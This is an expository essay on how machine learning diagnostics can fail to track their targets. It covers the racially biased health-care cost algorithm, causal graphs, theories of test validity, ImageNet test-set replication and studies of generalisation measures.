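# When machine learning diagnostics fail to track what they are meant to measure

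## Proxies, targets and the causes that connect them

In machine learning, a diagnostic is a number that researchers compute from a model to learn something they cannot observe directly, such as how well the model will perform on new data or whether it can still learn new tasks. The quantity they want to know is the *target*, and the one they measure in its place is the *proxy*. A diagnostic is useful only as long as the proxy and target move together, which depends on what causes each of them.

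### Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

A well-documented case comes from US health care, where health systems and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. The developers of one widely used tool wanted to know how much care each patient would need. Insurance claims record costs but not need, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's claims. They left race out of the inputs.

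Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited the tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* by comparing the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital with their health records. At the 97th percentile of risk, the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also indicated that the Black patients were sicker. The researchers then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

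The cause lay in the spending figures. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to distance, transport, and jobs or child care that compete with appointments, and to lower trust between Black patients and the medical system. A person who cannot get to a specialist costs the insurer less than an equally sick person who can. (The audit measured the spending gap itself; the explanations for it come from earlier literature.)

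An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median, so the algorithm predicted its proxy well for both groups. Predictive performance was also a poor guide for choosing a proxy. The researchers trained one new model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic conditions model, a modest difference, but the Black share of that group was 14.1% under the cost model and 26.7% under the other. The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, and a version trained to predict an index combining health and cost removed 84% of it.

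### Reading a causal graph

Need here is a *latent variable*, meaning that researchers can't observe it and have to use a model to infer it from things they can observe. Even a count of diagnosed illnesses is a proxy for need, because a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses a national survey that measured blood sugar directly and so detected diabetes that no doctor had diagnosed. Ordinary regression models trained on the diagnoses alone underestimated the risk. If Black patients at the audited hospital also received fewer diagnoses for the same illness, the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the real gap.

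Some writers use "proxy" only for a stand-in that differs in kind from its target, as spending differs from illness. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) prefers this narrow sense, but grants that in a broad sense all measurement involves proxies, since the variable of interest is never quite identical to the thing measured. The broad sense fits machine learning diagnostics better, because close and distant stand-ins raise the same causal questions.

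A causal graph has a point for each variable and arrows between them. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) surveys the several meanings people have given the arrows. This section uses the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), where an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. That is, changing X still changes Y when all the other variables in the graph are held at some suitable setting. A missing arrow means that there is no such direct influence.

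"Changing" here means an *intervention*. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding its usual causes, while everything else goes on working as before. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. Gas level and igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks:

- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas on high (3), the igniter pressed (1) and the meat on (1), the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If something else then sets the flame to low, Flame = 1 replaces the first equation. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because the effects of an intervention travel only forward along the arrows. A cook who used the flame as a proxy for the gas level would now misjudge the gas level. The intervention need not be deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's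 *Causation and Manipulability*, any suitably external causal process counts.

Three small graphs cover the basic ways in which a proxy P and a target T can come to be correlated.

- **T → P.** The target causes the proxy, as the temperature of a room drives a thermometer. Heat the room and the reading rises. Hold a match to the bulb and the reading also rises, while the room stays cold.
- **P → T.** The proxy causes the target. High blood pressure helps to bring on strokes, so doctors read it as a stand-in for strokes to come. Lowering the pressure should then prevent some strokes, but a treatment that prevents them by another route leaves the proxy where it was. (A proxy that researchers use in place of the target to judge the effect of a change is a *surrogate*.)
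- **P ← C → T.** A third variable C is a *common cause*: it influences both, and neither affects the other. Falling air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings the storm. Turning the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. Among days with the same air pressure, the correlation between needle and storm vanishes.

A researcher cannot tell from the correlation alone which graph produced it. Kusner and Loftus explain in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that many causal models could have generated the same data, so the modeller needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose among them.

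Real proxies tend to have more than one cause. Medical spending has at least two, need for care and access to it, and the developers wanted to capture only need. Stroke records have the same structure, because a stroke is recorded only when the patient seeks care and a doctor diagnoses it. *On the Hazards of Proxies II*, a blog post about prediction models, describes a model trained on about 200,000 emergency-room visits to predict a diagnosis of stroke. Its top predictors included colonoscopy, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have no direct relevance to stroke, but they are signs of heavy use of health care, as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* also notes, so they help the model predict who will be diagnosed.

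Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn the second arrow into a formal criterion. When the target causes the proxy, the proxy is unbiased between groups if P is independent of group membership given T. In the spending case, this would mean that race does not predict costs among equally ill people. The $1,801 gap suggests that it does. Using synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team, they tried to correct the bias by adding race to the model's inputs. This equalised costs for Black and White patients at the 55th percentile of risk, where doctors begin to consider a patient for the programme, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions. They treat chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health, which the diabetes survey gives some reason to doubt, and they acknowledge that their method needs at least one unbiased proxy to expose a biased one.

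### A proxy with two causes

A small invented example shows how far a high correlation can mislead. Suppose a laboratory has trained many models on different budgets. Let Z be the training budget and T the target, say the ability to solve new problems. Let U be a nuisance, something that raises the test score without being that ability, such as familiarity with the format of the test. The score P adds the two together:

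$T = Z + e_1, \quad U = Z + e_2, \quad P = T + U$

The budget has variance 1. The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent of the budget and of each other, and each has variance 0.25. In the graph, Z has arrows to T and U, which both have arrows to P.

Substituting gives $P = 2Z + e_1 + e_2$, so P has variance 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4.5. T has variance 1.25, and the covariance of P and T is 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. The correlation across past runs is therefore

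$2.25 / \sqrt{4.5 \times 1.25} \approx 0.95$

The same sum with U in place of T also comes to 0.95. On this evidence, P measures familiarity with the format exactly as well as it measures ability, although most people would accept a diagnostic with P's record.

Comparing only runs with the same budget holds Z fixed. The variance of P then drops to 0.5, that of T to 0.25, and the covariance to 0.25, which makes the correlation $0.25 / \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.25} \approx 0.71$. The share of the variation in T that P accounts for falls from 90% to 50%. Much of the original correlation came from the budget, which raised both P and T. Unlike in the barometer example, the correlation does not fall to zero, because T is one of the causes of P.

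P is an even worse guide to T when a researcher intervenes. Suppose a researcher raises only U by one unit, by training the model on the test's format. P also rises by one unit, but T doesn't change. A line fitted to the past runs has a slope of 2.25 / 4.5 = 0.5, so it would have predicted a gain of half a unit in T. Or suppose a new training method lowers U by two units for each unit it adds to T. P then changes by 1 − 2 = −1 for each unit gained in T, so a researcher who keeps only the changes that raise P will discard a method that improves T. The past runs gave no sign of either outcome, because T and U had largely risen and fallen together in them.

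### Describing, predicting and deciding what to change

Whether P in this example is a good proxy depends on what the researcher wants to use it for. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would happen if the world were different. The uses of a proxy can be divided the same way.

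*Describing a model* makes the lightest demand. A researcher who writes that the higher-scoring runs in a collection were also the more able ones needs P and T to go together in those runs, for whatever reason. A correlation of 0.95 is enough, common cause and nuisance included. (Whether the score deserves to go by the name "ability" at all is a matter of *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after.)

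*Predicting a new case* requires more, because the association has to hold outside the runs that established it. The association need not be causal, since a barometer forecasts storms without causing them, but the causes behind P must work in the new case as they did before. If the next run comes from the same laboratory, with a budget drawn from the same range, the fitted line predicts T with a typical error of about 0.35. If it comes from a laboratory whose training data resemble the test, so that U is one unit higher for the same T, the forecasts are half a unit too high on average. Adding inputs does not necessarily help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) went back to the health-care data and found that, when only a proxy is available for training, leaving out some predictors can make a risk tool both more accurate and more equitable. This makes sense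 if the omitted predictors carry information about access to care, which improves a forecast of spending but worsens a forecast of need.

*Deciding what to change* requires the most knowledge, because the researcher has to know how T will respond to an intervention that may never have occurred in the data. A rise in P indicates that T has improved only if P itself affects T, or if the intervention affects P only through T. Hernán and colleagues give the example of heart-failure patients, among whom an earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death. This does not mean that doctors would save lives by admitting fewer people.

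Holding other variables fixed can mislead, because the causal graph determines which ones should be fixed. Fixing the budget was informative above, but fixing birthweight is a mistake in studies of smoking in pregnancy. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, which makes smoking look protective. Smoking lowers birthweight, and the usual explanation is that a small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to be small for some more serious reason. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether a variable should be held fixed. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can quantify the accuracy of causal inferences from observational data.

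The care-management programme was a decision of this third kind. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, the hospital wanted to find the patients who would *benefit* most from extra care, which depends on the effect of an intervention. Health systems assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most, and the developers then used cost as a proxy for need. The audit examined only the second substitution, of cost for need.

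According to Hernán and colleagues, the distinction between prediction and causal inference stops mattering only when the rules of a system are known. In the game of Go, for example, a purely predictive program can work out what would follow from any move. Training a neural network falls somewhere between Go and medicine. There are no known rules for working out how a change in the training method will affect the finished model's abilities, but a researcher can retrain the model with one setting changed and measure what happens, which an epidemiologist cannot do with a patient.

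## What makes a measurement valid

In the laboratory example, correlations alone could not show whether the test score measured ability or familiarity with the test's format. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty measuring intelligence and anxiety, which, like ability, cannot be observed directly. They have variously based validity on a network of laws involving the attribute, on a causal link from the attribute to the score, and on the argument for interpreting the score a certain way.

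### A network of laws

Psychologists once commonly judged a test by its correlation with a *criterion*, an outcome they accepted as a true measure of what the test was meant to capture. No such outcome exists for a trait like anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed that such a trait, which they called a *construct*, gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A researcher validates a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

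In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits a theory of anxiety but is hard to explain by ambition. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the researcher has to judge which.

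Validity on this account comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes bound it. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that is related to creativity. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%.

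Few researchers test a measure against the network of relations that theory predicts for it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown as a result. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, doubts that such tests would settle whether a measure is valid. Suppose the network links intelligence positively to general knowledge and negatively to criminal behaviour, and an IQ test correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. These results match the theory, but they would match it equally well if the test measured some other attribute with the same two relations. A network as dense as those of physics might single out one attribute, but psychology has no network that dense.

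Cronbach and Meehl admitted that an incomplete network leaves a construct's meaning "underdetermined", and they expected further research to clarify it. But more correlations do not always help. In the laboratory example, any other quantity that depends only on the training budget would correlate equally with ability and with familiarity, so adding it to the network would not distinguish them.

The network can include experimental results as well as correlations. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest more powerful after an experimental intervention than after uncontrolled experience, and they discussed coaching as an example. Higher test scores after coaching count in favour of the test if pupils' intellectual work at school also improves, and against it if their schoolwork stays the same. The same check can be applied to a model by training it on the format of a test and then seeing whether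 it solves new problems any better.

### An attribute that causes the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test scores.

The main argument for this definition is that defining validity by correlation gives absurd results. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but weighing people does not measure their height. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, because both depend on the strength of the electrical discharge and its distance from the observer, but a device that records thunder does not measure lightning. This is the same common-cause graph as the barometer and the storm. Borsboom also points out that a correlation depends on the population. Among rods of equal length, a metre stick's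 readings cannot correlate with length, although each reading may be correct.

Borsboom claims that differences in intelligence between people produce differences in their IQ scores, though he allows for other causes. He does not claim that John's intelligence produces John's own score.

A dispute about whether an attribute exists is also a dispute about whether a test of it is valid. If intelligence does not exist, no test can measure it, even one that is useful for selecting students. Borsboom replies that "differences in intelligence exist" is hardly controversial, but this does little to settle the dispute, because people could differ in many separate skills without differing in any single attribute that could be called intelligence.

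The definition excludes some quantities. For example, researchers often compute socio-economic status from salary, education and neighbourhood, but the status does not cause the salary. Borsboom calls this indexing rather than measurement, and thinks the choice of what to include depends on convention and usefulness. On this view, an average over several benchmarks would also be an index unless a common ability causes the separate scores, a claim that researchers examine with factor models.

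The definition requires only that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the measurement. Taken literally, this makes medical spending a valid measure of need for care, since need exists and affects spending, even though spending understated the needs of Black patients. In the laboratory example, the score is valid for both ability and familiarity, since both cause it. Borsboom accepts such consequences, holding that validity has no degrees, that bias has no direct bearing on it, and that how *well* a test measures an attribute is a separate, technical question. For someone using a diagnostic, though, how well it measures the attribute is often the more urgent question.

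### An argument for an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, builds on this idea. A researcher first states what the scores are supposed to show and the steps and assumptions that lead to that conclusion, then checks whether the steps are coherent and the assumptions plausible. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, reports that the professional standards for testing in the United States similarly define validity as the degree of support for interpreting scores in a way that suits a proposed use.

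This approach handles the spending case better. The software's scores were well supported as forecasts of cost but poorly supported as a ranking of patients by need, because the two interpretations rest on different assumptions. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further and separates the support for what a score means from the support for using it. He considers these incompatible concerns that should not share the word "validity".

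Borsboom objects to the argument-based account of validity with a mock test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence supports this interpretation, so it is valid under that account, even though the test measures nothing. A defender of the account can accept this result, because the interpretation claims very little and reading the numbers as IQs would require another argument, which would fail.

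Whether a validity argument needs causal assumptions depends on its conclusion. A college that uses a test only to forecast grades needs only a lasting association between scores and grades. Someone who claims that the test measures reasoning has to assume that differences in reasoning, rather than in reading speed or coaching, produce most of the differences in scores. That assumption is causal, and the claim depends on it even if it is left unstated. If it is hard to establish, that is a reason to look for evidence or to claim less.

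An interpretation can also have good support and still be false, if nobody has thought of the assumption that fails. Borsboom therefore distinguishes *validity*, a property that a test has or lacks, from *validation*, the work of finding out whether the test has it. This distinction suggests a way to reconcile the causal and argument-based accounts, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, follow the philosopher S. Brian Hood in treating as complementary. The causal account describes what has to be true of the world for a test to measure something, and the argument-based account describes how people can justify believing it. The accounts still define "validity" differently, since Kane's validity changes as evidence comes in and Borsboom's does not. But treating them as complementary seems right, because a researcher who claims to have measured a latent ability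 is making a causal claim and needs an argument for it.

### The problem of coordination

Linking a quantity to a procedure for measuring it seems to require already having a measurement of that quantity. Philosophers of measurement call this the *problem of coordination*. Ideally, researchers could check an instrument by setting the attribute to known values and comparing the readings with them, but if they knew those values, they would have little need for the instrument.

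Thermometers show how hard it can be to validate a measurement. Suppose someone marks the height of the mercury in melting ice and in boiling water, then divides the distance into a hundred equal steps. The scale is accurate only if mercury expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. Testing this requires measuring the temperature, which takes a thermometer. Using a second thermometer filled with alcohol raises the same problem, because someone would have to show that alcohol expands evenly.

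Validation can begin with a crude standard and improve on it. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as a legitimate case of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. People first judged temperature by touch, for example. They had reason to take the height of a mercury column seriously because it roughly matched how hot things felt and observers agreed on the readings. The readings then revealed more regularity in nature than touch had. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the mercury. Finally, the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles too small to see, accounted for the mercury's expansion. By then, nobody would have corrected a thermometer because it disagreed with touch, even though touch had been the original standard.

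They tell a similar story about the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first trusted because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, a psychologist would ask what had distorted the teachers' view. The parallel with the thermometer is weaker than it seems, because no theory supports the intelligence scale as kinetic theory supports the thermometer. Borsboom mentions a study in which every theorist asked to define intelligence gave a slightly different answer.

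Iteration works only if the later evidence does not share the starting point's faults. In the health-care case, spending and diagnosed illnesses both depend on access to a doctor, so comparing them could not have exposed their shared bias. The blood-sugar survey provided better evidence. Agreement between a new neural network diagnostic and an older one is likewise weak evidence of validity if the same nuisance factor drives both.

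### From a benchmark score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the argument-based account to *predictive benchmarks*, which consist of a prediction problem, a shared dataset with part held back for testing, a scoring metric and a public ranking of models. They write the general form of an inference from a benchmark as

$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The scores and the assumptions together imply the conclusion; the scores alone do not. A researcher states the intended conclusion, specifies the conditions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

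They describe five inferences and give conditions that are sufficient for each, though weaker ones may do:

| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score or rank on the test data holds for new data from the same source | The models are independent of the test data; the data are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | The score or rank holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data; one metric is informative about others |
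| Conceptualisation | The score or rank holds for the task in general | The benchmark problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | The best models' score is the best that anyone could achieve on the task | The models are diverse and the dataset is large enough; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the scores by a certain rule | The rule reflects the costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful effects on the wider system |

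For claims about the general abilities of language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask for a theory of the ability and for test data that sample the behaviour the theory links to that ability.

### The second ImageNet

Their main case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers competed to sort into 1,000 classes. The error rate in its yearly challenge fell from 28.2% to 3.57% between 2010 and 2015, and many people read this as progress on image classification in general. But the test images stayed the same throughout, and researchers chose designs and settings by their scores on those images. This weakens the assumption that the models are independent of the test data.

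Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set of 10,000 images that had not been used to train or test any model. They took photographs from Flickr uploaded at around the same time as the originals, hired workers on the same online marketplace, and gave them closely matching instructions. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. It fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the model that had done best on the old images, and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012.

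To find the cause, they split the difference in error between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$

Here L is the error rate, and D and D′ are the distributions from which the old and new test sets came. The term $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is the sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 images, it should stay within about one point, far too little to explain the drop. The term $L_S - L_D$ is the effect of tuning models to the old test images. If tuning had produced much of the later progress, gains on the old set should shrink on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. This does not rule out a fixed penalty that reuse of the test set imposed on all models alike. The leading explanation is therefore $L_D - L_{D'}$, a difference between the images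 themselves.

Accuracy depended on how the test images were chosen. Recht and colleagues recorded what fraction of workers picked each photograph as an example of its class, and built three test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set with the most frequently picked images, 3.2 points lower with images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 11.8 points lower with images matched to the originals in how often workers picked them. This range of about 14 points is as wide as the range among nearly all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet. The drop on the matched set is puzzling, because its images should have been about as easy as the originals. As few as ten workers may have judged an image, which gives only a rough estimate of how often workers would pick it, so matching on that estimate could have left the new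 images harder than they appeared.

The ranking of the models barely moved. The model in first place fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but they had been only 0.4 points apart. AlexNet stayed 64th. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, as an illustration rather than an established explanation. Let model *j* have skill $s_j$, and let the difficulty of the images have mean μ and variance σ². The model's accuracy is then

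$\Phi\left(\dfrac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Take two models with skills 1 and 0.5 and images of equal difficulty, so that σ is 0. If μ is 0, they score 84% and 69%. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 50%. Both scores fall, the stronger model loses less, and the order stays the same. Difficulty is a cause of every score, but all the models face the same images, so it cannot change their order. This holds only as long as a single skill determines how well each model does.

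Evidence from other datasets also favours the ranking over the score. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, one study found that ImageNet scores ranked 16 models in almost the same order as other image-classification tasks did, and several newly built datasets again produced much lower scores with stable rankings. Even slight corruption of the images sharply reduces absolute accuracy. The task definition is also a problem, because roughly 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label but carry only one. The challenge compensated by giving full credit if the official label was among a model's first five guesses, so a model could receive full credit for guessing the right breed of dog along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". When experts supplied several labels per image, the differences between models shrank.

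Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but only much weaker claims about how often any of them will be right. Comparing models is enough for tracking progress in the field. A hospital or car maker that needs to know a model's error rate on its own images would have to test the model on them.

A ranking of models can be less reliable than a finding about how well they all perform. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 sociology contest, entrants submitted 160 models that predicted life outcomes for 15-year-olds, using data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. When researchers resampled the test data, the top-ranked model for grades changed more than half the time, but every model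 still predicted poorly. This does not show that life outcomes are unpredictable in principle, because the dataset had 12,942 features, about three for every family, and later interviews revealed influences that the survey had not recorded, such as one child's strong support network outside her immediate family.

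## Training diagnostics that share a cause with the target

A test on held-out data shows how well a neural network handles new examples, but not why. Two networks can classify every training image correctly and still differ widely in their error on new images. A network's *generalisation gap* is its error on new data minus its error on the training data. A *generalisation measure* is a number that researchers compute from the trained network, without held-out data, to predict that gap. A reliable measure would help explain why some networks generalise better than others.

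Many of these measures come from mathematical bounds, which are proofs that, with high probability, the gap is no larger than some expression. The expression may contain the number of weights in the network or their overall size. For the networks people actually use, nearly all the bounds are too loose to guarantee anything, so researchers instead check whether the expression rises and falls with the gap. This correlation can arise because something else affects both, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers the barometer reading and brings the storm.

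### Settings that move both the measure and the gap

Before training a network, an engineer chooses its *hyperparameters*, such as the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each layer (width) and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) point out that changing a hyperparameter can make a generalization measure and the generalization gap fall together in two ways. The change may lower the measure, which then reduces the gap. Or the hyperparameter may be a common cause, lowering both without either affecting the other.

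To separate these cases, they trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, brought the total above 10,000. They aimed to stop every network at the same low training loss, because otherwise the loss would have predicted the gap. They then compared more than 40 measures.

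The basic statistic is Kendall's τ, which compares how each pair of networks is ordered by the measure and by the gap. It is 1 if the two orders always match, −1 if they are always opposite, and about 0 if the measure and the gap are unrelated.

A measure can easily get a high τ for the wrong reason. In this collection, a measure that ranked networks only by depth, with ties broken at random, would reach 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, and averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure drops to 0.11 on this *granulated* coefficient, Ψ.

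| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (built on how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Parameter norm (overall size of the weights) | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm (built on products of weights along each route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
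| The true gap plus random noise (standard deviation 0.02) | 0.714 | 0.487 |

In theory, all the numbers should be positive, because a more complex network should overfit more. The spectral bound's numbers were negative for all seven hyperparameters. Sharpness, which reflects how little the weights can change before training errors appear, did best.

Jiang and colleagues also tested for the common cause directly. They calculated how much knowing which of two networks scores higher on a measure helps predict which has the larger gap, once the values of one or two hyperparameters are known. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores the direction of the relationship. For the spectral bound, it was about 0.22 when the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) was known, but only 0.08 when the depth was known, so most of the bound's information about the gap was information about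 depth.

Neither method removes common causes entirely. In each granulated comparison, one hyperparameter still differs, and it may affect the measure and the gap separately. Fixing all seven would leave no variation to analyse. The second test also assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some property of the network that a measure could capture. Jiang and colleagues call their coefficient "only a *small step*" towards the causal question. A high Ψ is still useful evidence for prediction, because a measure that responds correctly to seven different changes is less likely to be a proxy for just one of them.

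### Averages and worst cases

An average over seven hyperparameters can hide a failure on one. The sharpness measure with the best average (Ψ) scored 0.762 when the learning rate changed but only 0.148 when the dropout rate did (dropout switches off random units during training). Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest prediction, so researchers should look at the worst case.

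In their study, an environment is a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in one respect, such as two blocks of layers against three. They trained ten networks with each setting, from different random starting points, which gives 100 pairs to compare. For a measure C and a gap G, the *sign-error* in environment *e* is

$SE(e, C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \mathrm{sgn}(G' - G)\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(C' - C)\right]$

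where the unmarked letters belong to one network of the pair and the primed letters to the other, and sgn is +1 or −1 according to the direction of the difference. The sign-error is 0 if the measure always picks the network with the larger gap, 1 if it never does and 0.5 if it does no better than a coin flip. The *robust* sign-error is the largest value in any environment. A measure that is always right in 90 environments and always wrong in ten others has an average sign-error of 0.1 and a robust sign-error of 1.

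Dziugaite and colleagues applied this worst-case standard to 24 measures, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and about 10,000 training runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one environment, so none did better than chance in the worst case.

This standard is severe because a measure that does badly in one environment scores badly no matter how well it does in the others. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a reason to find out where each measure fails, and they do not expect a theory to hold under every change.

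Most measures correctly predicted the effect of *training-set size*, partly because all 24 have the general form $\sqrt{C/m}$, where *m* is the number of training examples. More data therefore lowers the measure unless *C* grows faster than *m*. Even a measure based on the number of weights, which doesn't depend on what the network has learned, gets the direction right when more data shrinks the gap. Measures that multiply together the sizes of the layers' weights still failed in some cases, rising with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

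Many measures failed in most environments when depth changed. The best exceptions were a few measures based on flatness, the opposite of sharpness. One of these did well when depth increased from three blocks to four but failed completely when it increased from four to five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10.

*Width* was harder to judge because the networks were all so large that extra width barely changed the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 environments showed a difference clearly above the noise from the finite test set, and in those, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1.

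For the learning rate, measures based on weight norms did better than the rest. This conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' results, in which sharpness followed the learning rate best and several norms moved the wrong way. Dziugaite and colleagues warn that the two studies examined different populations of networks. For example, most of the earlier networks used dropout, and none of the later ones did. So a measure's record with a hyperparameter may not carry over to networks trained differently.

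When Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a straight line from each measure to the size of the gap, many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a constant guess. The measures were more useful for estimating roughly how large a gap would be than for predicting the effect of one change.

If a set of variables fully determines an outcome, and the environments include every possible intervention on those variables, the formula that describes how they cause the outcome has the smallest worst-case error. Real studies cover far fewer environments, so a measure could predict the gap well in all of them without affecting it.

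### Rescaling the weights

Dziugaite and colleagues use a simpler classifier, the *support-vector machine*, to show how a quantity can predict a target without affecting it. The classifier has a list of weights, **w**, and sorts each example **x** into one of two classes by the sign of the product ⟨**w**, **x**⟩. The weights define a flat boundary, and the sign gives the side the example is on. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every sign unchanged, so the predictions stay the same.

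The training rule selects the shortest **w** for which every training example satisfies

$y\,\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x} \rangle \ge 1$

where *y* is the correct class, written as +1 or −1. With this rule, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, the *margin*, equals 1/‖**w**‖, where ‖**w**‖ is the length, or norm, of **w**. If the data lie within a radius ρ and there are *n* training examples, the error on new data is at most about ρ‖**w**‖/*n*, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors.

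Take 1,000 examples within a radius of 1. If the classes are far enough apart for a margin of 0.5, the norm is 2 and the expression comes to 0.002. If they are closer together and the margin is 0.1, the norm is 10 and the expression comes to 0.01. The norm is informative here because classes with more space between them are easier to separate. Now suppose someone divides the second classifier's weights by 100 after training. The norm drops to 0.1 and the expression to 0.0001, but the classifier makes exactly the same errors as before. (The proof no longer applies, because the new weights break the training rule.)

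The arrangement of the data affects both the norm and the error, but the norm does not affect the error. This is harmless as long as the training rule alone sets the norm. Dziugaite and colleagues add that requiring measures to be purely causal would exclude some that work well over a useful range of conditions.

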